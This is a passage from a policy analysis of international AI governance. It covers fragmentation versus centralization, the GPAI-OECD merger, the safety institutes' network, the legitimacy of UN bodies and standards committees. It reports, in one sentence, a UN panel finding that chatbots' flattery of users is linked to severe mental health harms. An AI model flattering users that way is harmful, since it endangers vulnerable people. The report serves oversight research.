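Cihon and colleagues use trade as evidence for both sides. The GATT and many regional, bilateral and sectoral agreements eventually came together in the WTO, so separate arrangements can become coordinated. But this took 47 years, from when the GATT took effect in 1948 to when the WTO opened in 1995. A process of the same length that began with the OECD's 2019 AI principles would end in 2066.

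The trade agreements also merged less completely than this account implies. In 1979 some GATT members signed separate codes on subjects such as subsidies and technical standards, and the WTO later turned several of these codes into rules for every member. But regional and bilateral deals continued, and countries have signed many more since 1995.

Trade also always had a center. The GATT already included most of the main trading powers, and the United States and the European Community forced the last step by withdrawing from the old agreement. The case shows that a strong center can absorb smaller agreements when its most powerful members want it to. It offers little evidence for or against Ostrom's claim that separate bodies can do well without merging.

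### How to find out

Since theory does not settle the matter, Cihon and colleagues propose to monitor the existing bodies with three tests:

- *Conflict:* Do the bodies' principles, rules or goals contradict or undermine one another?
- *Coordination:* Do the bodies support one another, for instance through liaison posts, joint projects or rules that reinforce each other?
- *Catalyst:* Do the bodies organize themselves to deal with problems that nobody covers yet?

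They suggest three kinds of evidence. Surveys would ask officials and experts what they see. Network analysis would map citations between documents, which could show which documents are most central and whether they fall into clusters that rarely cite each other. Text comparison would use software to check whether a sentence in one document implies or contradicts a sentence in another.

Text comparison can miss disagreement because vague documents seldom contradict each other. A 2019 study by Anna Jobin and colleagues examined 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines and found that apparent agreement on a few principles hid wide disagreement about what they meant. Software also cannot find a gap by comparing texts that don't mention the problem. Somebody has to list the problems first, and the list will reflect that person's view of AI.

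Cihon and colleagues suggest the OECD's AI Policy Observatory or the UN's coordination board as the reviewer. Both have the contacts and data to do the review, but each would be judging a field in which its own organization competes for work.

### Studies that map the field

Researchers have since done parts of this work, although most aimed to describe the field rather than monitor it. Lewin Schmitt's *Mapping global AI governance* (2021) sorted initiatives into a two-by-two matrix by the kind of actor that led them and whether they worked inside existing institutions. According to *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), Schmitt found that the emerging regime gravitated toward the OECD. This is some evidence that a center can form without anyone designing one.

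Counting initiatives is of limited use because the results depend heavily on what a study counts. Tallberg and colleagues cite an inventory in which international organizations launched slightly more initiatives than national authorities. But they also cite an OECD database with more than 700 national initiatives from 60 countries and territories. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 2023 mapping by Kluge Corrêa and colleagues in which companies and governments dominated and international organizations mattered less.

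Johannes Geith, Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg (2025) coded more than a hundred institutions. According to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026), they found no hierarchy, a concentration in Europe and only weak differences in function. The weak differences count against the idea that independent bodies will divide up the work, at least so far. Most of the 4,950 possible pairs among a hundred institutions have no subject in common, but nobody is responsible for checking the pairs that do.

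Guey and colleagues coded 15 prominent institutions and agreements themselves. They rated how much each one emphasizes various principles, at 0, 0.5 or 1, and combined five of the ratings into an index:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

The EU's AI Act scored −2, the network of government AI safety institutes −1, the UN's dialogue and scientific panel 0, UNESCO's ethics recommendation +1 and WAICO +2. None of the eight Western and like-minded bodies made closing the global gap in AI capacity a central goal, but six of the other seven did.

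These differences are real, but the index exaggerates how opposed they are. It subtracts ratings for rights and safety from ratings for development, as if a body had to choose between them. A body that gave full weight to all five principles would score +1, and one that ignored them all would score 0. The UN scores 0 even though it has the highest possible rating for development. Guey and colleagues also acknowledge that other researchers might score the cases differently and that they have not yet tested whether this happens. Different emphases could even help, if one group tests models and another trains officials.

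Other researchers have compared policy documents directly. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) examines 13 documents that the EU, the UN, the OECD and similar bodies issued between 2018 and 2025, and recommends ways to fill gaps in accountability and coordination. *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (2026) uses a language model to compare such documents against a fixed set of categories. Earlier studies each used their own coding scheme, so their results were hard to combine. Fixed categories would let a monitor repeat the comparison every year and see whether conflict was rising.

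### From a Canadian-French panel to an OECD program

Canada and France originally wanted a body that would do much of this monitoring itself. They announced plans for an International Panel on AI in June 2018, and Canada's prime minister presented its mandate at a G7 conference that December, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use* (2019). The Prime Minister of Canada said the panel would follow work at the G7, G20, OECD and UN, "identify gaps" and "maximise coordination". It was modelled on the UN's climate panel, which assesses research for governments. *The World Has a Plan to Rein in AI* (Simonite, 2020) gives the AI panel's early history.

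The United States, the only G7 member to hold out, joined in May 2020, after negotiators had changed the panel's scope. According to Inquirer's *US joins G7 artificial intelligence group to counter China* (2020), White House chief technology officer Michael Kratsios said that American officials had "worked very hard" to ensure the panel would not set standards or make policy. By then it had become the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI). The Trump administration had wanted a name that did not remind people of the climate panel, according to Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024).

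GPAI grew from 15 founding members to 29 in four years, but produced little of use. Brookings gives several reasons:

- Centers in Montreal and Paris ran the working groups, so other members felt that Canada and France were in control.
- Governments found it hard to pay money to centers that belonged to other governments. Funding was uncertain and staff left often.
- Experts thought they had joined to advise on policy, while governments wanted them to produce practical tools.

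Meanwhile the OECD, which hosted GPAI's secretariat, produced a definition of AI, a way to classify AI systems and a project to track AI incidents. So one group of experts inside the OECD and another attached to it were working on the same subject for largely the same governments.

The hosting agreement between Canada, France and the OECD was due to end in December 2023, which forced the members to negotiate (GPAI (2024)). In New Delhi in July 2024, they announced a merger. One stated aim was "reducing costs and duplication" (Science|Business, *Two global AI initiatives merge, aim to involve more developing countries* (2024)). GPAI kept its name but became an OECD program, and the two groups of experts combined. GPAI now has 46 member countries plus the EU. A new member must accept the OECD's AI principles, pay €20,000 a year and get the consent of all existing members (OECD, *About our work,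 partnerships and governance*).

The merger is a clear case of coordination without a central AI authority, though it was also a small step toward centralization. It was unusually easy because all but six of GPAI's member countries already belonged to the OECD. Removing the duplication still took four years, and it was prompted by an expiring contract rather than a review of the field. The result is closer to what Canada and France first wanted than to the body the United States agreed to join, because GPAI's work can now feed into the OECD's policy recommendations.

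GPAI also offers a modest link between blocs. Brazil and Serbia belong to it and have signed the WAICO agreement, although Guey and colleagues predicted little overlap between the two memberships. The two countries could tell each group what the other is doing, but nothing obliges them to.

### The summits and the safety institutes

A second line of cooperation began in Britain in 2023, with a series of summits and a network of government institutes that test advanced AI models.

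| Date | Meeting | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 2023 | AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park | Britain gathered governments, including the United States and China, to discuss the risks of advanced AI |
| May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | Governments promised to cooperate on safety science, and companies made safety commitments |
| November 2024 | Meeting in San Francisco | Ten members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes |
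| February 2025 | AI Action Summit, Paris | The United States and Britain declined to sign the declaration |
| December 2025 | Meeting in San Diego | The network dropped "safety" from its name, and Britain became its coordinator |
| February 2026 | AI Impact Summit, New Delhi | GPAI's council met alongside the summit |
| July 2026 | Meeting in Seoul | The network completed its first guidance on best practice |

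Each host chose its own theme, as the changing names suggest, and the series has no permanent staff to follow up on promises. The institutes have provided more continuity. The network's founders were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States, and the same ten were still members in July 2026. The United States therefore remained a member after Donald Trump's administration replaced Joe Biden's.

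The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, whose 2024 mission statement promised "a new phase of international cooperation on AI safety", is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name describes the network's method instead of its purpose. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The network's work is still useful for safety. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the 2026 guidance explains how outside evaluators should choose tests, make their results comparable and draw out a model's full abilities.

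This is close to what Ostrom would have hoped for. The members also divided open questions among themselves. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole AI systems instead of only the models inside them, Canada's about what evaluators should publish, and France's about what to do first when time and money are short. But the network took 20 months to agree on its first guidance, which is voluntary, and it has no Chinese member. Guey and colleagues rated its membership the narrowest of their 15 cases.

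### How the field does on the three tests

Outright contradictions between AI rules are hard to find. Two rules contradict each other only if nobody can obey both, for example if one country required developers to publish a model and another prohibited it. Most AI rules differ in how strict they are. An American order of June 2026 lets developers voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access before a release, and it explicitly creates no mandatory licensing. The EU's AI Act is binding, but a company can comply with both.

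Such differences still cause problems. Participants in a July 2026 forum that Brookings summarized warned that different methods of reporting AI incidents could make it hard to compare risks across jurisdictions. California and New York have coordinated their definitions of an incident, so regulators can fix the problem when they want to, but they don't have to. *Who Governs the Machine?* looks at companies whose AI agents need digital identities and access rights in several countries. If those countries' requirements conflict, no institution above the company can resolve the conflict.

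Governments also endorse texts in different forums that are in tension with each other. In September 2026 every G20 member backed the American principles against new AI regulators. On 9 November, four of those members, Britain, Canada, France and Japan, joined five other governments in a declaration on AI safety. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) commits signatories to strict compliance with safety standards, with independent evaluation and oversight by national authorities. Existing regulators could do this, so the texts are formally compatible, but they differ in emphasis and each government can quote whichever suits it. The lack of binding rules limits conflict, which may increase as rules get stricter.

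AI bodies do better on coordination. The G20 based its 2019 principles on the OECD's, and the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention use nearly the same definition of AI as the OECD. Officials are encouraging companies that report under the G7's Hiroshima process to use the OECD's incident categories. The Paris signatories agreed to build on existing frameworks and named the institutes' network.

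These links are fragile. The G7 updated the Hiroshima reporting framework in May 2026, but its leaders did not mention the process in their summit texts a month later. Joint scheduling is also patchy. Three UN-linked AI and digital meetings overlapped in Geneva in the second week of July. The overlap reduced travel, but a small delegation could not attend everything.

The results are weakest on the catalyst test. In 2020 Cihon and colleagues wrote that international law did not clearly cover two problems, AI-enabled cyberwarfare and high-level machine intelligence. The Paris signatories addressed parts of both, singling out cyber misuse and loss of control over AI. Nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, also signed and promised to be able to shut models down even during training and internal use. But the American and Chinese governments did not sign, nor did Google or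 any Chinese developer. In December 2026 Krasodomski still treated global guardrails against loss of control as something for Britain to secure.

Other gaps remain even among those willing to coordinate. Outsiders can see little of how developers manage risks internally beyond what the companies publish. The Paris signatories committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems but left most of the details open. They recognized the value of strengthening existing arrangements for reporting serious incidents and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help.

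When AI bodies organize themselves, they seem to fill the gaps governments care about most. In written submissions to the UN's dialogue on AI, governments were the only group to rank building countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. New bodies have followed that preference. WAICO promises training and access to AI. A commission of about 44 leaders and executives, launched in July 2026, made it its priority to connect people who are still offline.

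### Strengthening what exists

Many scholars accept that coordination is weak but still oppose a new central body. Huw Roberts, Emmie Hine, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi made this case in a 2024 article. They distinguished first-order problems, caused by competition between states, from second-order problems, caused by dysfunctional international institutions. Either kind could make a new organization fail. They concluded that strengthening existing institutions and coordinating them better was more politically realistic. The Carnegie Endowment reached a similar view that year and recommended several institutions with different members, mostly adapted from existing ones.

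One objection is that the existing institutions have the same dysfunctions, and that strengthening them needs the consent of the same competing states. The reply is that smaller steps need less consent. The GPAI merger supports this, because its members could fix one duplication without agreeing on how to govern the whole field. It is weaker evidence that states can close gaps that a major power wants to keep open.

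Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, treat duplication as an advantage. They compare AI governance to the internet, where data can take another route if one fails. They argue that several bodies working on the same problem would provide backups and natural experiments, and that some would succeed where others failed. They point out that no central body governs the internet, yet its technical standards work worldwide.

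The comparison with the internet has limits, some of which Kerry and colleagues acknowledge. AI raises much broader policy questions than connecting networks did, and engineers had to add security and privacy to the internet later. People also follow internet standards because they want to connect, whereas an AI developer may gain by ignoring a safety rule. The internet also had something like a center at first, because an American agency appointed the board of the organization that managed its addresses.

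Maas's book, which extends the 2020 framework, examines how institutions can stay effective and coherent while AI changes the tools they work with. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Architectures of Global AI Governance*, the book both traces the regime complex and provides scaffolding for new institutions, so Maas does not treat the two as alternatives. For example, a monitor could now use software to check thousands of pairs of policy documents for contradictions, more than any team could read, but finding a contradiction does not give anyone a reason to remove it.

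*High vs. Low AGI* (2025) accepts that regime-complex theory describes commercial AI reasonably well, with its standards bodies, ethics boards and overlapping laws, but argues that the theory fails for the most advanced systems, which states treat as strategic assets and compete over with tools such as export controls. If so, more liaison between secretariats will not help govern these systems, which are the most dangerous.

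Participants in the Brookings forum noted that Chinese AI law now uses the categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk from the international AI safety reports. Rivals can therefore learn from the same research without belonging to the same institution or trusting each other. But borrowing categories requires little of a government, and participants disagreed about whether Chinese policymakers would take catastrophic risks seriously before they saw evidence of human-level AI.

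## Which arrangement is more legitimate?

Governments that trust the same research on AI can still disagree about who is entitled to write rules based on it. They are disagreeing about legitimacy, which has two meanings. An institution is legitimate in the moral sense if it has a right to rule, and in the sociological sense if the people and governments it tries to govern believe it has that right. An institution can have one kind of legitimacy without the other, since people may reject a fair institution or support one that ignores those who have no voice in it.

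The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane applied this distinction to international institutions in a 2006 article. They argued that the consent of member governments does not by itself give an institution the right to rule, because many governments don't represent their own people and weak ones often have little choice about joining. They also thought global democracy was out of reach for now, and proposed a less demanding standard. An institution should have the continuing consent of democratic governments, avoid serious injustice, achieve something that feasible alternatives would not, and keep to its stated goals and procedures. It should also publish enough for outsiders to check whether it does.

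### Participation, procedure and results

Fritz Scharpf, a political scientist who studied the European Union, separated the legitimacy that comes from people's participation in decisions from the legitimacy that comes from solving their problems. Vivien Schmidt later added the quality of the process in between. Applied to AI governance, these ideas lead to different questions:

- *Participation:* Can the people whom a decision affects influence it, directly or through representatives?
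- *Fair procedure:* Do the decision-makers work openly, follow known rules, declare their interests and answer for mistakes?
- *Results:* Does the institution reduce harm or spread benefits?

Schmidt argued that good results can partly make up for weak participation, and strong participation for poor results, but that a fair procedure cannot make up for the absence of good results or participation. A corrupt procedure can discredit both.

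Tallberg and colleagues point out that most researchers who judge AI governance start from results, identifying a possible harm and looking for rules that would prevent it. Two of Tallberg's co-authors, the political theorists Eva Erman and Markus Furendal, argued in a separate 2022 article that this approach is incomplete because political legitimacy requires at least a minimum of democracy. They concluded that much of existing global AI governance falls short. Tallberg and colleagues give the example of Google and the EU, which both say that AI should not reinforce biases. If legitimacy requires democracy, it matters which of them sets the rule, even if the results are the same, because voters elect the European Parliament and the governments of EU countries, while Google's managers answer to shareholders.

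Tallberg and colleagues also distinguish access to power from the exercise of power. Access means that affected people have a say, and exercise means that decisions take effect in an accountable way. On this view, a forum open to everyone offers access to very little power if it makes no decisions.

Cihon and colleagues say little about legitimacy directly. They point out that the cost of following many institutions can shut out civil society groups, which favors centralization. But they also report a claim that polycentric arrangements are more legitimate. That claim is most convincing when small institutions are close to the people they govern, like the police departments that Ostrom studied. The OECD and the G7 are no closer to most of the world's people than the UN is, and most governments don't belong to either.

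### The case for a universal body

*Governing AI for Humanity*, the September 2024 final report of the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI, gives the best-known figures on exclusion. It covers seven international AI initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD's and G20's principles, the Council of Europe's convention and the declarations from the Bletchley and Seoul summits. Only the G7 countries had taken part in all seven, while 118 countries, mostly in the global South, had taken part in none. Those 118 are 61% of the UN's 193 members. Mills (2026), in *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules*, connects the figure of 118 to China's growing support among developing countries.

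A government with no large AI developer on its territory can restrict what its people use, but it has little say over how companies abroad build their systems. An international forum may be its only chance to influence that, so it loses more from exclusion than the United States or China would. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) argues that the UN must therefore take the lead.

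The figure of 118 countries overstates the exclusion because it ignores population. China, India, Indonesia and Brazil all belong to the G20, whose members have about two thirds of the world's population, so the 118 countries can have at most about a third. The count also deliberately leaves out UN initiatives, such as the ethics recommendation that UNESCO's members adopted in 2021. Most of the seven initiatives are voluntary, so outsiders mainly lost the chance to shape texts that others later copied. That loss still matters, as the spread of the OECD's definition of AI shows.

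### The case against

When each country has one vote, people in small countries are far more heavily represented than people in large ones. Tuvalu has about 10,000 inhabitants and India more than 1.4 billion, yet each has one vote in the UN General Assembly, so a Tuvaluan's share of a vote is about 140,000 times as large as an Indian's. Allocating votes by population would fix this, but India and China would together hold about a third of the total, which other governments would be unlikely to accept.

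A universal body also includes governments that imprison their critics. By Buchanan and Keohane's reasoning, such a government's vote does not express its people's consent. Developing countries often ask for AI rules that respect sovereignty. Such rules can protect a poor country from foreign pressure, but they can also protect a government from criticism of how it uses facial recognition at home.

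Excluding such governments would not give their people a voice either, and it would leave out China, one of the two leading AI powers. Smaller forums have the same problem, since China, Russia and Saudi Arabia are all members of the G20.

Including every country may also weaken the results, because a text that 193 governments can accept is likely to be vague. If a few capable countries made AI safer, everyone else would benefit without taking part. But safety is only part of what people want from AI. Many governments care most about building their own AI capacity, and a small group of rich countries could do excellent work on safety while ignoring that priority.

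### How the UN chose its scientific panel

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created by consensus two institutions that test these arguments. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI consists of 40 experts who assess existing research. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting where governments, companies and civil society discuss policy. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, Iraq spoke for the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, and said developing countries' full inclusion was "key". Denmark, speaking for the EU, emphasized that the panel should be scientifically independent.

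The UN tried to satisfy both demands in the way it chose the members:

1. The resolution provided for an open call for nominations, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*.
2. More than 2,600 candidates came forward (Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*).
3. The ITU, UNESCO and the UN's digital technology office reviewed them, as Particle.news' *UN General Assembly Appoints 40-Member Scientific Panel on AI After Recorded Vote* reports.
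4. Secretary-General António Guterres recommended 40 people. They come from 37 countries, according to Mila, the Montreal research institute founded by Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel.
5. The General Assembly voted on the list as a whole on 12 February 2026.

Members of the UN's scientific panel on AI serve for three years as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. The General Assembly approved the 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. Another 72 countries did not vote. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favor, as did Russia and China, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

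The General Assembly voted once on all 40 names, so no government could reject an individual member. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records that Ukraine supported the panel but had "serious reservations" about the expert nominated by Russia, who Ukraine said helped run a leading state-owned bank. A separate vote on each name would have let governments block people with obvious conflicts of interest, but also scientists whose findings they disliked.

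### The American objection

The United States asked for the recorded vote in February. Its representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and told the UN to focus on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" new technologies.

The panel has no power to regulate anything. Its terms of reference ask for a "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report once a year. The objection makes more sense as a worry about what might follow, because a widely trusted assessment of the risks would make it harder to argue against rules. It is also a recent position:

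| Date | UN decision on AI | Result | American position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2024 | First General Assembly resolution on AI | Consensus | Sponsored it |
| September 2024 | Global Digital Compact, which promised the panel and the Dialogue | No vote | Accepted it |
| August 2025 | Creation of the panel and the Dialogue | Consensus | Did not force a vote |
| February 2026 | Appointment of the panel's members | 117 to 2, with 2 abstentions | Voted against |
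| November 2026 | Committee draft on the UN's role in AI | 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions | Opposed it |

The Biden administration was in office for the first two decisions and the Trump administration for the rest. In September 2025, Michael Kratsios, by then the director of the White House science office, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control over AI. The United States still sent an adviser from his office to the Dialogue, according to Brookings, and the adviser spoke about adoption and economic growth.

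American opposition harms a scientific panel much less than it would harm a UN regulator. The panel works mostly from published research, which it can read without anyone's permission. A regulator would need its inspectors to have access to data centers and unreleased models, most of which are in the United States.

### What the panel and the Dialogue have produced

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in March 2026 and published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July. The report warns that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. It also warns that policymakers need evidence in order to act, but that it may be too late by the time the evidence is clear. According to Brookings, the panel found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle doubles roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling them lag behind. The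 report also documents links between chatbots' tendency to flatter users and severe mental health harms.

Bengio said at the launch that science cannot currently guarantee that AI "will not cause catastrophic harm" as it grows more capable (Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026)). The other co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, warned that humanity would not realize AI's promised gains if the world did not change course. The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027 (United Nations (2026)).

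The Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The United Nations promised on its website, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, that "every country has a seat at the table". Delegations from 163 countries attended, as did more than 60 ministers and 1,000 other organizations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. All 193 members had the right to attend, but 30 were absent. Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian ambassador who co-chaired the meeting with El Salvador's Egriselda López, acknowledged criticism that the organizers could not accommodate every country and pointed to efforts to help pay for attendance (Global Network Initiative).

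Written participation was broader. The organizers received over 1,500 submissions. The Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* notes that more than half came from Asia and Africa and that civil society sent the largest share. This is unusual for an AI forum, although more than three quarters of the world's people live on those two continents.

The results are much thinner. In September the co-chairs published a summary with four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

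- AI could do much for development if countries weigh the opportunities against the risks and build up their own capacity.
- Countries remain far apart in computing power, data and skills.
- Developers and governments should protect human rights, and children in particular, throughout the life of an AI system.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

Guterres also announced an AI child safety pledge, a network for capacity building, a global fund for AI and an initiative on environmental transparency (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026, *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*). Few governments would object to any of this, and none of it obliges anyone to act. The fund could matter a great deal to poorer countries if donors contribute to it.

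At a Brookings forum later in July, several participants saw the Geneva meeting as the first real chance for governments in the global South to shape AI governance. Others found the discussion abstract. Both descriptions are fair, and little more could be expected from a two-day first meeting. But by Scharpf's standard, the Dialogue's legitimacy rests almost entirely on who took part, and this legitimacy will be harder to sustain if later meetings also produce little.

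### Scientific independence and political balance

Scientists need to be independent of governments to be credible, but governments tend to ignore findings they had no part in. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes how the panel's founders handled this problem.

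Governments help choose the UN climate panel's questions, review its drafts and approve the summary for policymakers, while scientists assess the evidence and write the reports. This involvement makes it difficult for governments to disown the result, but it also slows the work. Each round of reports takes six to seven years, and approval has become harder as climate policy has become more divisive. At that pace, a report on AI would describe systems no longer in use.

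The AI panel reports every year, and governments do not approve its text. Developing countries had wanted governments to have a limited way to guide the panel's administration, and they had wanted a bigger part in nominating experts. Rich countries opposed any channel for government influence. Their position protects the science, but they also give up less by taking it, because the panel summarizes existing research, much of which comes from rich countries and from AI companies. Even with members from 37 countries, the panel may therefore reflect the priorities of a few.

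Governments agreed more easily that the panel should be independent of technology companies. Yet four of its 40 members work mainly for large American ones. They bring knowledge that is hard to find elsewhere, but they may also have to assess their employers' products. In September 2026, Ahmed reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* that the panel also had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Such ties don't show that anyone changed a finding. Whether they matter depends on what members disclose and when they step aside.

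Governments could not agree on detailed operating principles for the panel, Oweke writes, so they adopted a vague resolution that did not specify how the panel should settle its procedures. At the February vote, Britain urged the members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish what they decided. A week after the preliminary report came out, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, objected that the report still did not explain how the panel understands, secures and demonstrates its independence. In Schmidt's terms, this is a failure of procedure. It is the easiest weakness to repair because the members can fix much of it without asking governments.

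The panel's co-chairs also declined to recommend policies, saying this would politicize the evidence. The terms of reference left them little choice. But the panel will find it harder to separate evidence from advice in one of its planned briefs, on how well different governance instruments work. A finding that voluntary commitments fail would amount to advice even if the panel presented it only as evidence.

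Researchers had proposed other ways to divide the work. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested that a separate advisory council review the annual report and add footnotes, so that readers could see objections without the scientists having to change their text. Carnegie Endowment recommended in 2024 that independent scientists write a separate annual report on the risks of advanced AI, because a UN body that tried to produce both reports might lose speed, focus and independence. The current arrangement is similar, with the international AI safety report that began with the Bletchley summit continuing alongside the UN panel. Bengio chairs the safety report and co-chairs the panel, so the two are less independent of each other than Carnegie's argument would suggest.

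### The vote in November and the 2027 review

Governments have not agreed on what kind of institution should come next. The Geneva co-chairs wrote that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026).

The committee vote in November showed some of these differences. Russia had introduced a draft affirming the UN's role in bringing countries together on non-military uses of AI. China had called for UN-centered regulation in its "Xiong'an Vision" the month before, according to Mills. Cuba argued that developing countries need a meaningful part in writing the rules.

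The 57 votes against the draft do not show opposition to a universal forum. EconoTimes reports that the EU objected because the draft tried to influence a separate UN digital process before substantive talks had begun, while Canada, Australia and New Zealand had mainly procedural complaints. The EU, Canada and Australia had all welcomed the panel in February. The United States complained that the draft favored particular technologies. Mexico voted for the draft but asked governments to respect the existing mandates of the panel and the Dialogue. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the next Dialogue.

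That meeting will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea as co-chairs. Their task is harder than their predecessors' because, besides running the meeting, they must hold consultations in which governments agree on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance. These will feed into a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027. Guterres will have stepped down by then, so a new secretary-general will inherit the negotiations and the initiatives he announced in Geneva.

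The panel's members serve until February 2029, but according to Brookings, the Dialogue's mandate covers only one more session. Governments that want the Dialogue to continue will have to renew its mandate. Those that want it to do more than host talks will have to persuade countries that could not agree in November on a text about the UN's role in discussions.

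## How could technical standards coordinate countries without a central regulator?

Governments would not have to create or empower a UN body if they could coordinate through organizations that already write rules for technology. Cihon proposed this in the 2019 report that opened the debate. A technical standard specifies how a product should work or how an organization should carry out a task, and expert committees already write thousands of them for worldwide use. The argument has four steps:

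1. Governments compete to attract AI companies, so each may regulate less than it would if the others were bound by the same rules.
2. International standards can reduce this danger by spreading safer practices and by giving rival developers and governments some reason to trust each other.
3. Existing standards bodies can write them, because they have long experience of turning disagreements among experts into a single text.
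4. Companies can ignore a standard in principle, but trade rules, national laws, government purchasing and large customers can make this costly.

The first step is the least certain. Cihon acknowledges that researchers have rarely observed such races to the bottom, because companies and policies change slowly, but he expects both to change faster in AI because the stakes are higher.

He argues that a laboratory can build trust with rivals by publicly committing to a standard, which shows them something about its safety practices without revealing its models. He also says that standards would make AI cheaper to develop and sell across borders. This could speed up the race he worries about. He answers that safety standards would offset the effect, but he also says that standards for safe research need a deliberate effort, while those that help business will appear without one.

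### How the committees work

Three organizations matter most here. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are federations of national standards bodies. In 1987 they set up a joint committee on information technology, which has published about 3,000 standards, including the JPEG image format. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is a professional association whose standards include Wi-Fi and Ethernet.

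ISO and IEC created a joint subcommittee for AI, known as SC 42, in 2018. The United States and China both wanted to lead it. According to Cihon, they settled on an American secretariat, a chair who worked for Huawei in the United States, and a first meeting in Beijing. This compromise was unusual because few efforts to govern AI included China at the time.

ISO/IEC (2026) sets out the current procedure. By default, it goes like this:

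1. Members of the committee vote on a proposal for 12 weeks. Two thirds of those voting must approve it, and four or five of them, depending on the committee's size, must promise to send experts.
2. A working group of experts writes a draft.
3. Members comment on the draft for at least eight weeks, and the group revises it until the committee's chair judges that there is consensus.
4. All national standards bodies vote on the result for 12 weeks.
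5. If the draft passes but needs technical changes, they usually vote on a final version for another six weeks.

The votes and comments alone take 38 weeks. Cihon says that a standard normally takes no more than four years from start to publication.

Consensus here means "general agreement" without sustained opposition on substantial issues from an important part of the interests concerned. The chair decides which opposition counts as important. The committee must hear objectors and try to satisfy them. Objectors can appeal a decision but can't veto it.

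In the later votes, a draft needs support from two thirds of the committee's participating members that vote, and no more than a quarter of all votes can be against it. Suppose 30 participating members vote and nobody else does. A split of 20 to 10 meets the first condition but fails the second, so the draft needs 23 votes in favor. If ten other countries vote in favor, the same 20 to 10 split is enough, because the ten votes against are exactly a quarter of 40. A country that votes no must give technical reasons, or its vote does not count.

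Russia's objections were enough to weaken the text in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, but in an ISO vote Russia would have cast only one negative vote. Governments tolerate the possibility of being outvoted partly because they don't have to adopt the resulting standard.

IEEE is organized around individuals and companies instead of countries, and its meetings are open to anyone interested. According to IEEE (2023), at least 75% of those voting must approve a draft, and the group must consider every negative vote that comes with comments. IEEE SA's *Standards Board Bylaws* also forbid any company or interest to dominate the process. If one does, the board can count all of the dominant party's votes as one.

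Cihon considered SC 42 a better place than the IEEE for long-term work on AI. Governments write ISO standards into their laws, but he found no law that required an IEEE standard. ISO also had more experience with standards that companies are tempted to break.

### Two kinds of incentive

Cihon divides standards by companies' incentives to follow them. A *network standard* is one companies want to follow because others do, such as a Wi-Fi protocol. An *enforced standard* is one they are tempted to break, because following it is costly and much of the benefit goes to others. He also separates standards for products from standards for processes, which cover how an organization does its work.

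| | Product | Process |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network | Wi-Fi connections (IEEE 802.11) | Quality management (ISO 9001) |
| Enforced | Paper from sustainably managed forests (Forest Stewardship Council) | Environmental management (ISO 14001) |

Some standards fit more than one row. Cihon counts the information security standard, ISO/IEC 27001, as a network standard because it helps companies do business with one another. But poor security also exposes customers' data, and a company may be tempted to save money at its customers' expense.

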